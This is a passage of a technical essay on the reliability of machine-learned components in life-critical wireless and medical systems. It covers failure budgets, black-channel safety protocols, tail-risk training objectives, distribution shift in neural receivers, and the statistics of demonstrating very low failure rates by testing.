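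A learned component is therefore easier to justify where the model's decision matters only in rare events, or where a simpler mechanism limits the effect of each error. A surgical robot could display the prediction on the surgeon's screen instead of acting on it. If the robot did act on it, fixed limits on speed and position could keep a single wrong prediction from moving an instrument far, and those limits would meet much of the safety requirement.

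### Does a model fail at random?

A failure rate can be divided among components only if each component has one. Hardware components do, because parts wear out at unpredictable times and manufacturers can estimate how often by observing many identical parts. Standards call these random hardware failures. Software bugs cause systematic failures, which produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur and can be removed only by changing the design or the way people make or use the product. Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately assign no failure probability to software and instead require stricter development methods where the consequences of failure are worse. IEC 61508 also generally treats software faults as systematic.

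Engineers disagree about whether a model's errors are systematic or random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that they are systematic, and that methods developed for random hardware failures, including fault trees, do not reveal the design problems behind them. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) similarly compares biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues instead that an AI has a failure probability, so engineers must assign it part of the budget for dangerous failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine learning is inherently stochastic and therefore subject to random errors.

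The white paper's argument fits the training process better than the finished model. A trained model that has stopped learning normally gives the same output for the same input. If it misreads a particular heart trace once, it will misread that trace every time. What varies is which traces arrive, and Pai uses this to define a failure probability for a model that is itself entirely predictable:

*P*(error) = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over every input *x* that the model gets wrong

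Suppose the alarm filter always misses one rare rhythm and handles all others correctly. If that rhythm accounts for one dangerous event in 2,000, the filter's miss probability is 1 in 2,000, which equals its share in the example above. In a hospital where the rhythm is ten times as common, the same filter misses one dangerous event in 200.

So a model can have a failure rate, but the rate depends on both the model and its surroundings. Engineers also can't lower it by adding a spare, as they can with a battery, because a second copy of the filter would miss the same rhythm. A patient who had that rhythm ten times would get no alarm any of those times. Khlaaf is right that a number does not find or remove such a blind spot. But that is a weaker objection to setting a number at all, because without one the designer could not tell how many misses to allow for the link and the display.

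The technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards accepts statistical evaluation as a way to show that a model meets its numerical safety requirement, but only as a confidence limit on the error rate, valid if the test data resemble the data in use. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers statistical methods possible in theory but still controversial for safety-related software.

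### Networks that need not be trusted

A hospital cannot assess every scheduler and router between a surgeon and a robot, especially on a public network. Industrial engineers handle a similar problem with the black channel principle. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the consolidated edition of IEC 61784-3, defines a black channel as a communication system "containing one or more elements without evidence of design or validation" under IEC 61508. Safety devices at both ends add their own checks to the messages, and the network only carries them.

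The OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes one such protocol, intended for industrial equipment up to SIL 4 and suitable for wireless links. The receiver performs the protocol's four main checks.

| Check | Errors it detects |
|---|---|
| Message number | Lost, repeated, inserted or out-of-order messages, and false safety messages |
| Time limit for a reply | Lost, late or repeated messages |
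| Sender's identity | Misdirected messages and false safety messages |
| Check value computed from the data | Corrupted data and false safety messages |

The receiver discards a faulty message. If errors become too frequent, it switches to fail-safe values, such as a command to stop. The OPC Foundation therefore requires no additional functional safety assessment of the network itself. Some errors still escape detection, but the OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* puts their rate below 4 per 10 billion hours for uses up to SIL 3. That ceiling is 0.4% of the upper limit for SIL 3, compared with the 1 to 2% that Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* gives as the typical share for a link.

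With this arrangement, a learned scheduler or link-adaptation function in a factory need not be part of the safety argument. If the scheduler delays the messages from an emergency-stop button, the timer in the machine runs out and the machine stops. If a learned decoder rebuilt a packet with plausible but wrong bits, the packet would almost certainly fail to match its check value.

However, the learned function must lie entirely between the two end points. A compression model on a chest patch changes the heart trace before the patch computes the check value, and an alarm filter acts after the server has verified that value, so the safety argument must still cover both. The end points also need proper development. According to the IEC, adding a safety protocol to an ordinary device is not enough to make it a safety device.

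### When stopping is dangerous

With a black channel, network faults stop the machine, and the number of stops depends on the slowest messages. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent industrial safety messages over several networks in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic. With the strongest security settings, Wi-Fi 6 had a mean latency of 5.5 ms, but its slowest message took 77 ms. Private 5G was slower on average, at 30.9 ms, but its maximum was 59 ms. A time limit of 60 ms would have stopped the machine at least once over Wi-Fi and never over 5G. The researchers conclude that 5G has a bounded worst-case latency, but they recorded only 10,000 cycles for each configuration. A surgical robot sending one message per millisecond would send that many in ten seconds, so the test could have missed much longer delays.

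In a factory, an unnecessary stop mainly reduces output. A surgical robot, however, may stop while the surgeon is controlling a bleed, or while a clamp is cutting off the blood supply to a kidney. The OPC protocol can prolong the stop, because after repeated errors the fail-safe state ends only when an operator acknowledges it manually. A stopped robot is in a safe state only if someone can continue the operation in time, as the local surgeon could in the operations between Shanghai and Kuwait.

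When stopping can injure the patient, the network needs a limit on how often it causes a stop. Suppose, again for illustration, that a stop injures one patient in 1,000 when no surgeon is ready at the robot, and that the tolerable rate is one injury per million hours. The network may then cause one stop per 1,000 hours. If a prepared local surgeon cuts the chance of injury to 1 in 100,000, the network may cause one stop every ten hours. A learned scheduler allotted a tenth of these stops could cause one per 10,000 hours without the surgeon and one per 100 hours with the surgeon. In both cases, the safety argument must cover the scheduler again, although the content of its messages still doesn't need to be trusted.

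The OPC Foundation treats a second network path as an optional way to increase availability. During an operation, a second path is also a safety measure because it prevents dangerous stops, as long as no single fault can disable both paths.

A heart monitor cannot stop safely, because the patient goes unobserved until someone arrives. Lost messages therefore count toward the link's share of the permitted misses, which is why that share was 30% in the example instead of the 1 or 2% typical in industry.

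## Why do ordinary learning methods miss these requirements?

In the earlier example, an alarm filter may miss at most 5 dangerous heart rhythms in 10,000. Ordinary training does not aim for a limit of this kind. It adjusts a model until the average error on past examples is as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ), summed over the examples *i* = 1 to *N*

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, such as a stretch of heart trace, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. The model *f* computes its output from the input and the parameters *θ*, which training adjusts. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is. Learned radio receivers train the same way. For example, *Learning During Detection* (Obeed and Jian, 2026) averages the loss over the small units of time and frequency that make up a received signal.

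Each example has the weight 1/*N*, whether an error on it would be harmless or fatal.

### How 99.999% can be worthless

Suppose the filter classifies the heart trace in 36-second segments, and a dangerous rhythm fills one of the 100,000 segments in every 1,000 monitored hours. A filter that never lets an alarm through classifies 99,999 of those segments correctly, so it is 99.999% accurate but misses every dangerous rhythm. Another filter catches every dangerous rhythm but lets through ten false alarms in the same period. It is 99.99% accurate, so its average error is ten times that of the first filter.

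In practice, training usually minimises a smoother loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but the rare event can still count for little. If the filter gives the dangerous rhythm a probability of 1 in 100,000, the loss on that segment is about 11.5. If 100,000 ordinary segments have an average loss of 0.001, their total loss is 100. Cutting the loss on ordinary segments by 12% then reduces the overall total about as much as learning to recognise the dangerous rhythm.

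Communication engineers had this problem before they used machine learning. *Statistical Tools and Methodologies for Ultrareliable Low-Latency Communication* (López, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 tutorial's conclusion that designers of URLLC, the 5G service class for very reliable and fast messages, must work with the tails of distributions instead of averages.

### The blockage experiment

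An experiment with a radio link showed that the model with the lowest average error may not make the fewest extreme errors. *Extreme URLLC* (Park, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2020) describes a 60 GHz link that two walking people blocked at random. A camera that also measured depth filmed the scene at 30 frames a second. A neural network had to predict the received signal strength 120 milliseconds ahead, which would give a base station time to prepare another path. A surgical robot would receive 120 messages in that time.

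The study compared three sets of inputs: past signal strength, camera images, and both together. Signal strength alone gave little warning of a blockage, because the signal stays strong until a person steps into its path. Images alone did not capture the short-term fluctuations between blockages. The combination had the lowest mean error and detected the start and end of blockages precisely, but the network that used only images made the fewest extremely large errors.

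One possible explanation is that recent signal strength is an excellent guide most of the time but misleading just before a blockage, so training on average error would reward the network for relying on it. A test with two pedestrians and one link is too small to show how common this is, but a developer who compared only the mean errors would have chosen the wrong network for an alarm link.

Averages remain a common measure of error. *Autonomous CSI Prediction Framework for O-RAN-Enabled 5G mmWave Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports that the normalised mean square error of a channel predictor for vehicles rises only a little when the forecast extends from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The longer forecast gives more warning, but this average does not show how often the forecast is badly wrong.

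### Too few examples of rare events

A model also has few examples of rare events to learn from. In the earlier example, one rare rhythm accounted for one in 2,000 dangerous events, so it would occur once in two million monitored hours. A hospital with 500 beds would need about 46 years to record 100 examples of it.

Radio data are easier to collect, but Luo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reasoning for Wireless Communications and Networking*, consider it impractical to gather examples of every possible network condition. According to *Sim2Field* (2025), extensive field measurements would be the most accurate source but are too expensive for operators at scale. Developers therefore often train on simulated channels, which do not accurately represent any particular place.

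The way researchers prepare data can remove the hardest cases. In *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers*, Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2026) recorded transmissions at eight sites. They decoded each recording to find out which bits had been sent, which they needed for training, and discarded the recordings that failed the error check, fewer than 1% of the total. This hardly affects a study of typical performance, but the reliability of a link that is allowed to lose only two packets in a million depends on what happens in those discarded cases.

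Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System*, kept many failed transmissions in their data by taking the correct bits from a later successful retransmission. Packets whose retransmissions all failed would still be missing, and these are the most serious losses for a patient's alarm.

### Missing doubt and false confidence

An ordinary signal-strength predictor outputs a single number. That number does not indicate whether the training data contained thousands of similar situations or none, so the rest of the system cannot determine when to prepare for an error. Park and colleagues list this lack of a reliability estimate among the main obstacles to using neural networks in URLLC.

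Classification models usually output probabilities, but these can be too high. A learned receiver outputs, for each bit, the logarithm of the odds that it is a one rather than a zero. The error-correcting decoder then gives more weight to bits whose odds are further from even.

Obeed and Jian tested these odds in a simulation. On a channel like the one in training, the receiver's confidence matched how often it was right. The delay spread measures how far apart in time a radio signal and its echoes arrive. When it rose to 450–500 nanoseconds, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew 23-fold, and the log-odds were about 50% too large.

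That excess matters most for the bits with the highest stated confidence. If the same factor applied to every bit, a bit with stated log-odds of 3 would be wrong 12% of the time instead of 5%, and a bit with stated log-odds of 10 would be wrong about 1 time in 860 instead of about 1 in 22,000.

*When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (Elnashar, 2026) describes a neural receiver that became useless because it was overconfident. A 5G transmission includes pilots, known signals that the receiver uses to estimate how the channel has distorted the data. The standard permits several pilot arrangements, but this publicly available receiver was trained only on those with one or two pilot symbols per time slot. Elnashar simulated it with three. An extra pilot gives a conventional receiver more information, and the conventional receiver in the simulation lost no data blocks at a signal-to-noise ratio of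 8 decibels. The neural receiver lost every block at 4 decibels and above.

At high signal strength, the neural receiver gave odds of more than four to one in favour of the wrong value for about 7% of bits. These odds were in their normal range, so checking their size would not have revealed the fault. In a real network, the packet's check value would almost certainly catch the errors, but a retransmission with the same pilot setting would probably fail too, cutting off a heart monitor on that link even next to the base station.

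### Changed conditions

Average loss measures a model's errors only under the conditions in the training data. When the conditions in use differ from those, the difference is called distribution shift. In recent measurements, the effect of this shift on wireless models ranged from barely noticeable to complete failure.

*Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven … Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three receivers over the air in a corridor with a corner: a conventional receiver, a neural receiver trained on 3GPP's standard channel models, and a neural receiver trained on a detailed simulation of that corridor. The table gives mean data rates in megabits per second at three of the five positions.

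| Position | Conventional | Neural, standard channels | Neural, this corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in line of sight | 15.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 |
| 4, out of sight at the corner | 4.1 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| 5, out of sight | 3.4 | 0 | 3.7 |

The receiver trained for the corridor was fastest at all five positions. The receiver trained on standard channels was slower than the conventional one at the three positions in the table, and it delivered nothing at position 5. A hospital that bought it based on simulated results could have ended up with a dead spot where the conventional receiver worked.

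Luostari and colleagues found a much milder effect. They trained a receiver on measurements from seven sites and tested it at an eighth, an industrial area with steel halls that they measured from a moving vehicle. At the familiar sites, the receiver reached a bit error rate of one in ten with about 41% less signal power than a simple conventional receiver needed. At the new site, it still needed 36% less. Training on real measurements from varied places probably helped, since a version trained only on simulations did worse. But they note that a stronger conventional receiver exists, and they tested only error rates of one in ten and one in a hundred before error correction, so the results give little evidence about rare failures.

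Conditions at a single site can also change over time. Wiesmayr and colleagues measured a laboratory in November 2025 and again in June 2026. They fine-tuned receivers, which means they continued training finished models on a smaller, more specific set of data. Receivers fine-tuned on data from one date lost more blocks on the other, but still fewer than receivers without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also reduce performance elsewhere. In the study by Luostari and colleagues, adapting the receiver to the industrial site made it slightly less sensitive at the other seven sites.

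Network operators themselves cause shifts in the data. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a cell to a live 5G test network, a routine upgrade. Afterward, 8% of the traffic did not resemble the training data, and on that part a model for predicting data rates was wrong by more than 10 megabits per second. A second model, meant to detect faults, classified harmless interference from the new cell as an attack and raised many false alarms. An average over all traffic would have made the failure look smaller, because the other 92% resembled the training data.

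Even a change in the number of users can be enough to make a learned system miss its service requirements. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) describes pairs of learned network-control applications in which one was trained at a lower load than the other. At the higher load, every pair exceeded the permitted loss of service quality. Updating a control setting during operation brought 18 of 20 pairs back within the limit in one arrangement and 12 of 20 in the other.

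### Retraining may come too late

A model can learn the new conditions, but it needs time and correct answers to learn from. Park and colleagues state that this works only if training finishes in much less time than the channel takes to change.

Obeed and Jian's receiver learns during use from known, randomly placed pilots. When the simulated delay spread jumped by 150 nanoseconds, the receiver took 200 milliseconds to bring its bit error rate back below one in a thousand. After a jump of 250 nanoseconds, it took 2.2 seconds to get below one in 10,000. A receiver that did not adapt never recovered. The delay spread normally changes over seconds as a person moves, so the learning receiver could follow gradual changes well. But a surgical robot would send 2,200 messages during a 2.2-second recovery, and its survival time is one millisecond.

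For the network models of Yu and colleagues, updating took 20 and 29 minutes, hardly less than training new ones from scratch.

Learning in use can also increase errors. Obeed and Jian compared their method with a common alternative, in which the receiver treats its own decoded messages as the correct answers. When conditions became difficult, decoding failed and the receiver learned from wrong answers. Its bit error rate reached 11%, compared with 4.5% without any adaptation. Their own method stayed below 0.9%, but it introduced about one bit error in 10,000 when the channel was easy and a fixed receiver made practically none. They therefore recommend updating only after a detected change, which makes the receiver dependent on a reliable detector.

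### Training for the worst cases

Developers can replace the average in the training objective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share *α* of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a form suited to training, in which *E* denotes an average over all cases:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds *t*, of *t* + *E*[max(*L* − *t*, 0)]/*α*

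Suppose two models each make 100 forecasts of signal strength, and *α* is 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 95 forecasts | 1 dB | 2 dB |
| Error in the other 5 | 20 dB | 6 dB |
| Average error | 1.95 dB | 2.2 dB |
| CVaR at 5% | 20 dB | 6 dB |

For model A, a threshold of 1 dB gives the smallest value. Five forecasts each exceed it by 19 dB, so the average excess over all 100 is 0.95 dB. Dividing by 0.05 gives 19 dB, and adding the threshold gives a CVaR of 20 dB. Ordinary training would select model A, while training on CVaR would select model B.

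Hashmi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2025), in *Ultra-Reliable Risk-Aggregated Sum Rate Maximization via Model-Aided Deep Learning*, used this objective for a neural network that shapes a base station's transmissions to several users. It eliminated deep drops in each user's data rate and kept the average rate adequate.

It is difficult to choose *α*, the share of worst cases that the objective covers. At 5%, the objective covers the worst 5,000 of the 100,000 heart-trace segments, only one of which contains a dangerous rhythm. At 1 in 100,000, it could focus on that rhythm, but training would use only one segment in every 100,000. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to make up for the scarce data with extreme value theory, which estimates the far tail from less extreme observations. A developer could instead count each missed dangerous rhythm as a thousand errors.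 Neither method helps with a rhythm that is absent from the data and unlike anything in them.

### Putting a number on doubt

Bayesian methods provide the measure of uncertainty that ordinary learning methods lack. They use many sets of parameters that fit the data reasonably well, rather than only the best-fitting set, and weight each by its plausibility. When the resulting predictions differ widely, the uncertainty is high.

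Park and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that outputs a variance with each prediction. In a scenario with 20 pairs of vehicles, each transmitter predicted how old its safety messages would be on arrival. With more samples, the variance fell and large errors became rarer.

Ensembles are a simpler approximation. A developer trains, say, five networks from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If four give a heart trace a 2% probability of danger and the fifth gives it 90%, the filter can let the alarm through. But all five usually learn from the same data, so if a rhythm is missing from it, all five may output 2%, and their agreement will look like certainty. Five networks also need about five times the computation of one, which is a problem for a component with a one-millisecond deadline.

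Bayesian methods have a related weakness, because their uncertainty estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Conformal prediction makes weaker assumptions, but it is a calibration step applied after training.

### Preparing for change

Developers who expect conditions to vary can train on that variation. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) compares two learned link-adaptation functions in simulation, one trained for a single type of traffic and the other on randomly varied networks. The function trained on varied networks matched the specialized one on that type of traffic and achieved roughly fourfold and twofold gains over it on two other types.

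Meta-learning trains a model on many environments so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Ye and colleagues cite a receiver that adapted using only a few pilot signals. They also warn that adaptation uses measurements and computing time, and that a model may overreact to a brief fluctuation.

Yu and colleagues used meta-learning and an emulator, a software imitation of the upgraded network, to adapt the models before switching on the new cell. The fault detector was then ready within 1.3 to 2.4 minutes instead of 20, and its accuracy was 89 to 98% from the start, compared with 30 to 50% for the old model. This worked because the operator had planned the change and could imitate it. Stadium evacuations and damaged masts are unplanned, and ambulance crews need the network most at those times.

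### Building in the physics

A model needs fewer training examples if it does not have to learn what engineers already understand. In deep unfolding, for instance, developers take an algorithm that repeats a calculation, turn each repetition into a layer of a neural network, and train only selected parameters.

Wiesmayr and colleagues compared three receivers with different amounts of built-in knowledge on real 5G measurements. The most flexible had about 440,000 adjustable parameters, a hybrid had 2,500, and an unfolded conventional receiver had 30. Fine-tuning on local data helped the first two substantially. It cut the hybrid's share of lost blocks from 35% to 24% in a small laboratory and from 46% to 24% on an office floor. The unfolded receiver gained very little because it had only 30 parameters to adjust.

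But the lowest error rate in the study came from a largely conventional receiver. It used a standard method of channel estimation with statistics measured on site, and it passed information back and forth between signal detection and error correction. Local data were valuable even without a large neural network. Such a design is attractive for a life-critical link because engineers can examine each step. However, training cannot correct a wrong assumption that designers build into its structure.

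### Conventional designs also rest on assumptions

Conventional receivers rely on mathematical models of the channel, which can also be wrong. Park and colleagues criticise 5G's approach to URLLC for assuming a static channel model that omits changing conditions and poorly understood rare events.

Fast movement is one example. In Elnashar's simulations, the conventional receiver failed at every signal strength when the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, reached 500 hertz. At the simulated carrier frequency, this corresponds to about 150 km/h. An ambulance on a motorway could approach that speed. The neural receiver, which had been trained on such shifts, still worked. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) similarly reports that, at 100 metres per second, even a stronger signal could not bring a conventional receiver's error rate below a certain level.

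The neural receiver was clearly better than the conventional one in three of Elnashar's 16 scenarios, equal in ten, and worse in one. It failed completely with the unfamiliar pilot setting, but was the only one that worked at the highest speed. Chen and colleagues measured an even larger advantage at the corner of their corridor, where the receiver trained for the site was four times as fast as the conventional one. Refusing to use learned components would therefore also be risky, since some patients would lose a connection that a learned receiver could have kept.

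*Has The Physical Layer Matured?* notes that engineers can analyse a classical receiver's performance under a specified channel model, whereas a neural network's behaviour under distribution shift is much harder to characterise. If an ambulance service asked at what speed a classical receiver stops working, the manufacturer should be able to calculate an answer that is valid as long as the channel model holds. For a neural receiver, the manufacturer would have to find out by testing.

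## How much testing shows a failure rate of one in a million?

A manufacturer can find out how often a neural receiver fails by running it many times and counting the failures. When failures are rare, this takes a very large number of runs, even if every one succeeds. If a component fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, it completes *n* trials without a failure with probability

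(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

A good test makes this probability small for any component that is not reliable enough. Let *d* be the largest acceptable chance of passing a component whose failure probability is *p* or worse. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to *d* gives the length of the test:

*n* = ln(1/*d*)/*p*

With *d* at 5%, the logarithm is nearly 3. It therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a component fails less than once in a million trials. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 million.

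The 95% means that a component that fails once in a million trials or more often has at most a one in 20 chance of passing the test. It isn't the probability that a component is good enough once it has passed, which also depends on how good such components usually are.

The table applies the formula to earlier examples and to the strictest safety integrity level.

| Requirement | Failure-free test at 95% confidence | Time |
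|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter: 5 misses in 10,000 dangerous rhythms | 6,000 dangerous rhythms | about 16 months of monitoring in a 500-bed hospital |
| Radio link: one lost message in a million | 3 million messages | 50 minutes at 1,000 messages a second |
| Movement predictor: one dangerous error per million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years on one robot |
| Strictest limit for SIL 4: one dangerous failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years on one device |

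### What one failure does

If the test plan permits one failure, the chance of passing is (1 + *np*)e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74, so the test needs 4.74 million trials instead of 3 million. A tester who planned for 3 million and saw one failure can claim only a rate below 1.6 in a million.

Extending the test after a failure weakens it. A component with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by continuing to 4.74 million trials, the component can still pass, and its overall probability of passing rises to 7.6%. If developers retrain the model to correct the failure, the count has to restart from zero, because retraining can change the output for inputs that the old version handled correctly.

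The test also rejects many good components. One that fails once in 10 million trials, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. A component would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million to pass the test 19 times out of 20.

### When trials are not independent

The 50-minute figure in the table holds only if each message is an independent trial. Suppose instead that radio conditions change only every 100 milliseconds, and that the 100 messages sent in that time all succeed or all fail. Each interval then counts as one trial, so the test needs 3 million intervals, which take about 83 hours and 300 million messages.

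Statisticians call this smaller number the effective sample size. For intervals of *m* messages, it is approximately

*n*(effective) = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between failures in the same interval. The example above has a correlation of 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 would lengthen the test from 50 minutes to about nine hours.

Some conditions change much more slowly. A month of testing in one ward covers many movements of staff and equipment, but only one building. Similarly, if 6,000 dangerous rhythms come from 60 people, and the filter's success depends mainly on the shape of each person's heart trace, the test has closer to 60 independent trials than 6,000. Even with no failures, the tester can conclude only that the filter fails for less than about 5% of patients.

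### The 32 remote operations

In the Chinese randomised trial, Wang and colleagues recorded no failures in 32 remote operations. For such a small number, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − *d*^(1/*n*), which is 8.9%. A system that failed in one operation out of 11 would have had about a 5% chance of completing all 32 without a failure. The local operations had one failure in 31, which gives a bound of about 14%.

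The true failure rates may be far lower. The investigators planned the trial assuming a success rate of at least 98% in both groups, based on earlier results. But a system with a 98% success rate would complete 32 operations in a row only about half the time, so the perfect record is weak evidence that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 2%.

The operations also shared a robot model and four network routes, so they were not fully independent. Adding the 18 successful operations from the smaller Chinese trial would lower the bound to 5.8%. The target for remote surgery implies a rate of one interrupted operation in 3,500, and a trial would need about 10,500 uninterrupted operations to confirm that rate.

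### One failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument that testing cannot confirm the strictest reliability targets. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

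They then examined possible shortcuts, including reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly the rate falls as developers remove bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

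Running tests faster than real time helps only if the function runs rarely. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. The alarm filter is therefore easier to test this way than the movement predictor, because a computer can replay 6,000 recorded rhythms quickly. Collecting the recordings and establishing the correct answer for each is harder. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often makes a test slower than real use.

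Redundancy does not remove the problem either. Two separately written programs would rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They found that even combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would often fall short by several orders of magnitude. By the time they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs were reliable enough. If that method misses one wrong output in every 100,000 runs, a billion simulated runs cannot establish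 a failure rate of one in a million.

Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in 10 million demands, while a newer British design was allowed at most one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

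The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its users can collect. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common belief that they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours requires 3 million hours of operation, which 1,000 heart monitors in continuous use would supply in about four months if they fail independently and staff discover every missed alarm. Surgical robots would take longer because no hospital has 1,000 of them operating around the clock.

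### Reliable on average or reliable on this link

A transmitter that learns from its surroundings adds another source of uncertainty, because it may measure the channel at unusually good or bad moments. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication* (Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski, 2018) studies a transmitter that measures the channel *n* times and then chooses a data rate. An outage occurs when the channel is later too weak for that rate. If the measurements miss the weak moments, the transmitter chooses too high a rate and outages become too frequent.

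The study defines two kinds of guarantee. Averaged reliability limits the outage probability averaged over all sets of measurements the transmitter might have taken. Probably correct reliability limits the chance, *ξ*, that the outage probability on a particular link exceeds the target.

Suppose a manufacturer installs 100 links with a target of 10 outages in a million. If 99 of them have one outage in a million and the last has 900, the average is just under 10, which meets the target. But the patient on the last link has 90 times the permitted risk. Angjelichinoski and colleagues consider averaged reliability suitable where the transmitter measures the channel again before each transmission, as one in a moving vehicle might. They recommend the stricter guarantee for static surroundings, where one unlucky set of measurements would affect many later transmissions. By that reasoning, averaged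 reliability could suit an ambulance, but a fixed link in an operating room would need the stricter guarantee.

The amount of data also depends on what the transmitter already knows. If it knows nothing about the channel, it can choose a rate that the weakest measured signal would just have supported. The mean outage probability is then 1/(*n* + 1), so a target of one in a million requires about a million measurements. With fewer, the method permits no transmission at all. For probably correct reliability, the condition is

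(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ≤ *ξ*

where *ε* is the target outage probability. This is the zero-failure bound again, and it requires 3 million measurements when *ξ* is 5% and 6.9 million when *ξ* is 0.1%. In the study's numerical comparison, the stricter guarantee needed almost ten times as many measurements as the averaged one.

A transmitter that knows the channel's mathematical form needs far fewer measurements. In Rayleigh fading, a standard model for signals that arrive only as scattered reflections, the average signal power determines the whole distribution. Fewer than ten measurements were enough for a nearly optimal transmission rate under averaged reliability.

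If the assumed form is wrong, however, the guarantee can fail badly. The Rayleigh assumption is too cautious when a strong direct signal is also present, which wastes capacity, but other channels fade more deeply than it predicts. For the most extreme channel in the study, the approximate formula gives an outage probability of 0.8√*ε*. A link designed for one outage in a million would then have about one in 1,250, and more measurements would not fix this while the transmitter kept the wrong model.

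### Extrapolating from less extreme values

Extreme value theory assumes less about the distribution because it models only the tail. Bennis, Debbah and Poor (2018), in *Ultra-Reliable and Low-Latency Wireless Communication*, present its main theorem for this purpose. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If *X* is a delay and *ζ* is the share of delays above the threshold, then

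*P*(*X* > *u* + *y*) ≈ *ζ*(1 + *κy*/*σ*)^(−1/*κ*)

The scale *σ* measures how far delays above the threshold typically exceed it. The shape *κ* determines how quickly larger delays become rare. When *κ* is zero the tail is exponential, when it is positive the tail is heavier, and when it is negative the delay has a fixed maximum.

Suppose an engineer records 100,000 delays, of which 100 exceed 20 milliseconds. Fitting the formula to those 100 gives a scale of 2 milliseconds and a shape of 0.2. For a deadline of 50 milliseconds, *y* is 30, so the bracket equals 4. Raising that to the power of −5 gives 1 in 1,024. Multiplying by 1 in 1,000, the share of delays above the threshold, gives about one late message in a million. The zero-failure test would have needed 30 times as many messages.

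The result is very sensitive to the shape, as the table shows for an unchanged scale.

| Shape | Messages later than 50 ms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.3 | 1 in 290,000 |

With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of the shape is about 0.12. An error of that size is ordinary, and it could change the answer by a factor of three in one direction or more than nine in the other. A lower threshold would supply more values, but López and colleagues warn that the formula may then describe the extremes poorly, while a higher threshold leaves too few values to fit. In their own example, they used 1/*p* measurements for a target of *p*, so the number of measurements grew as fast as it would have without extrapolation.

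Extrapolation also assumes that extreme delays have the same causes as the long delays used to fit the curve. Suppose the 100 long delays all came from queues, but a failed handover between base stations also holds back one message in 200,000 for half a second. A sample of 100,000 messages has a 61% chance of including no message delayed this way. The fitted curve would still predict one late message in a million, although the true rate is about six in a million. López and colleagues add that the data must already contain some rare events and that conditions must stay the same during collection, although interference and congestion change.

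Angjelichinoski and colleagues tested a simpler version of this approach, which fits a power law to the weakest 1% of channel measurements. It needed fewer measurements than the method without a model and was less vulnerable to a wrong assumption than the Rayleigh method. On some channels it still gave rates that were too high. They conclude that it provides no strict guarantee.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

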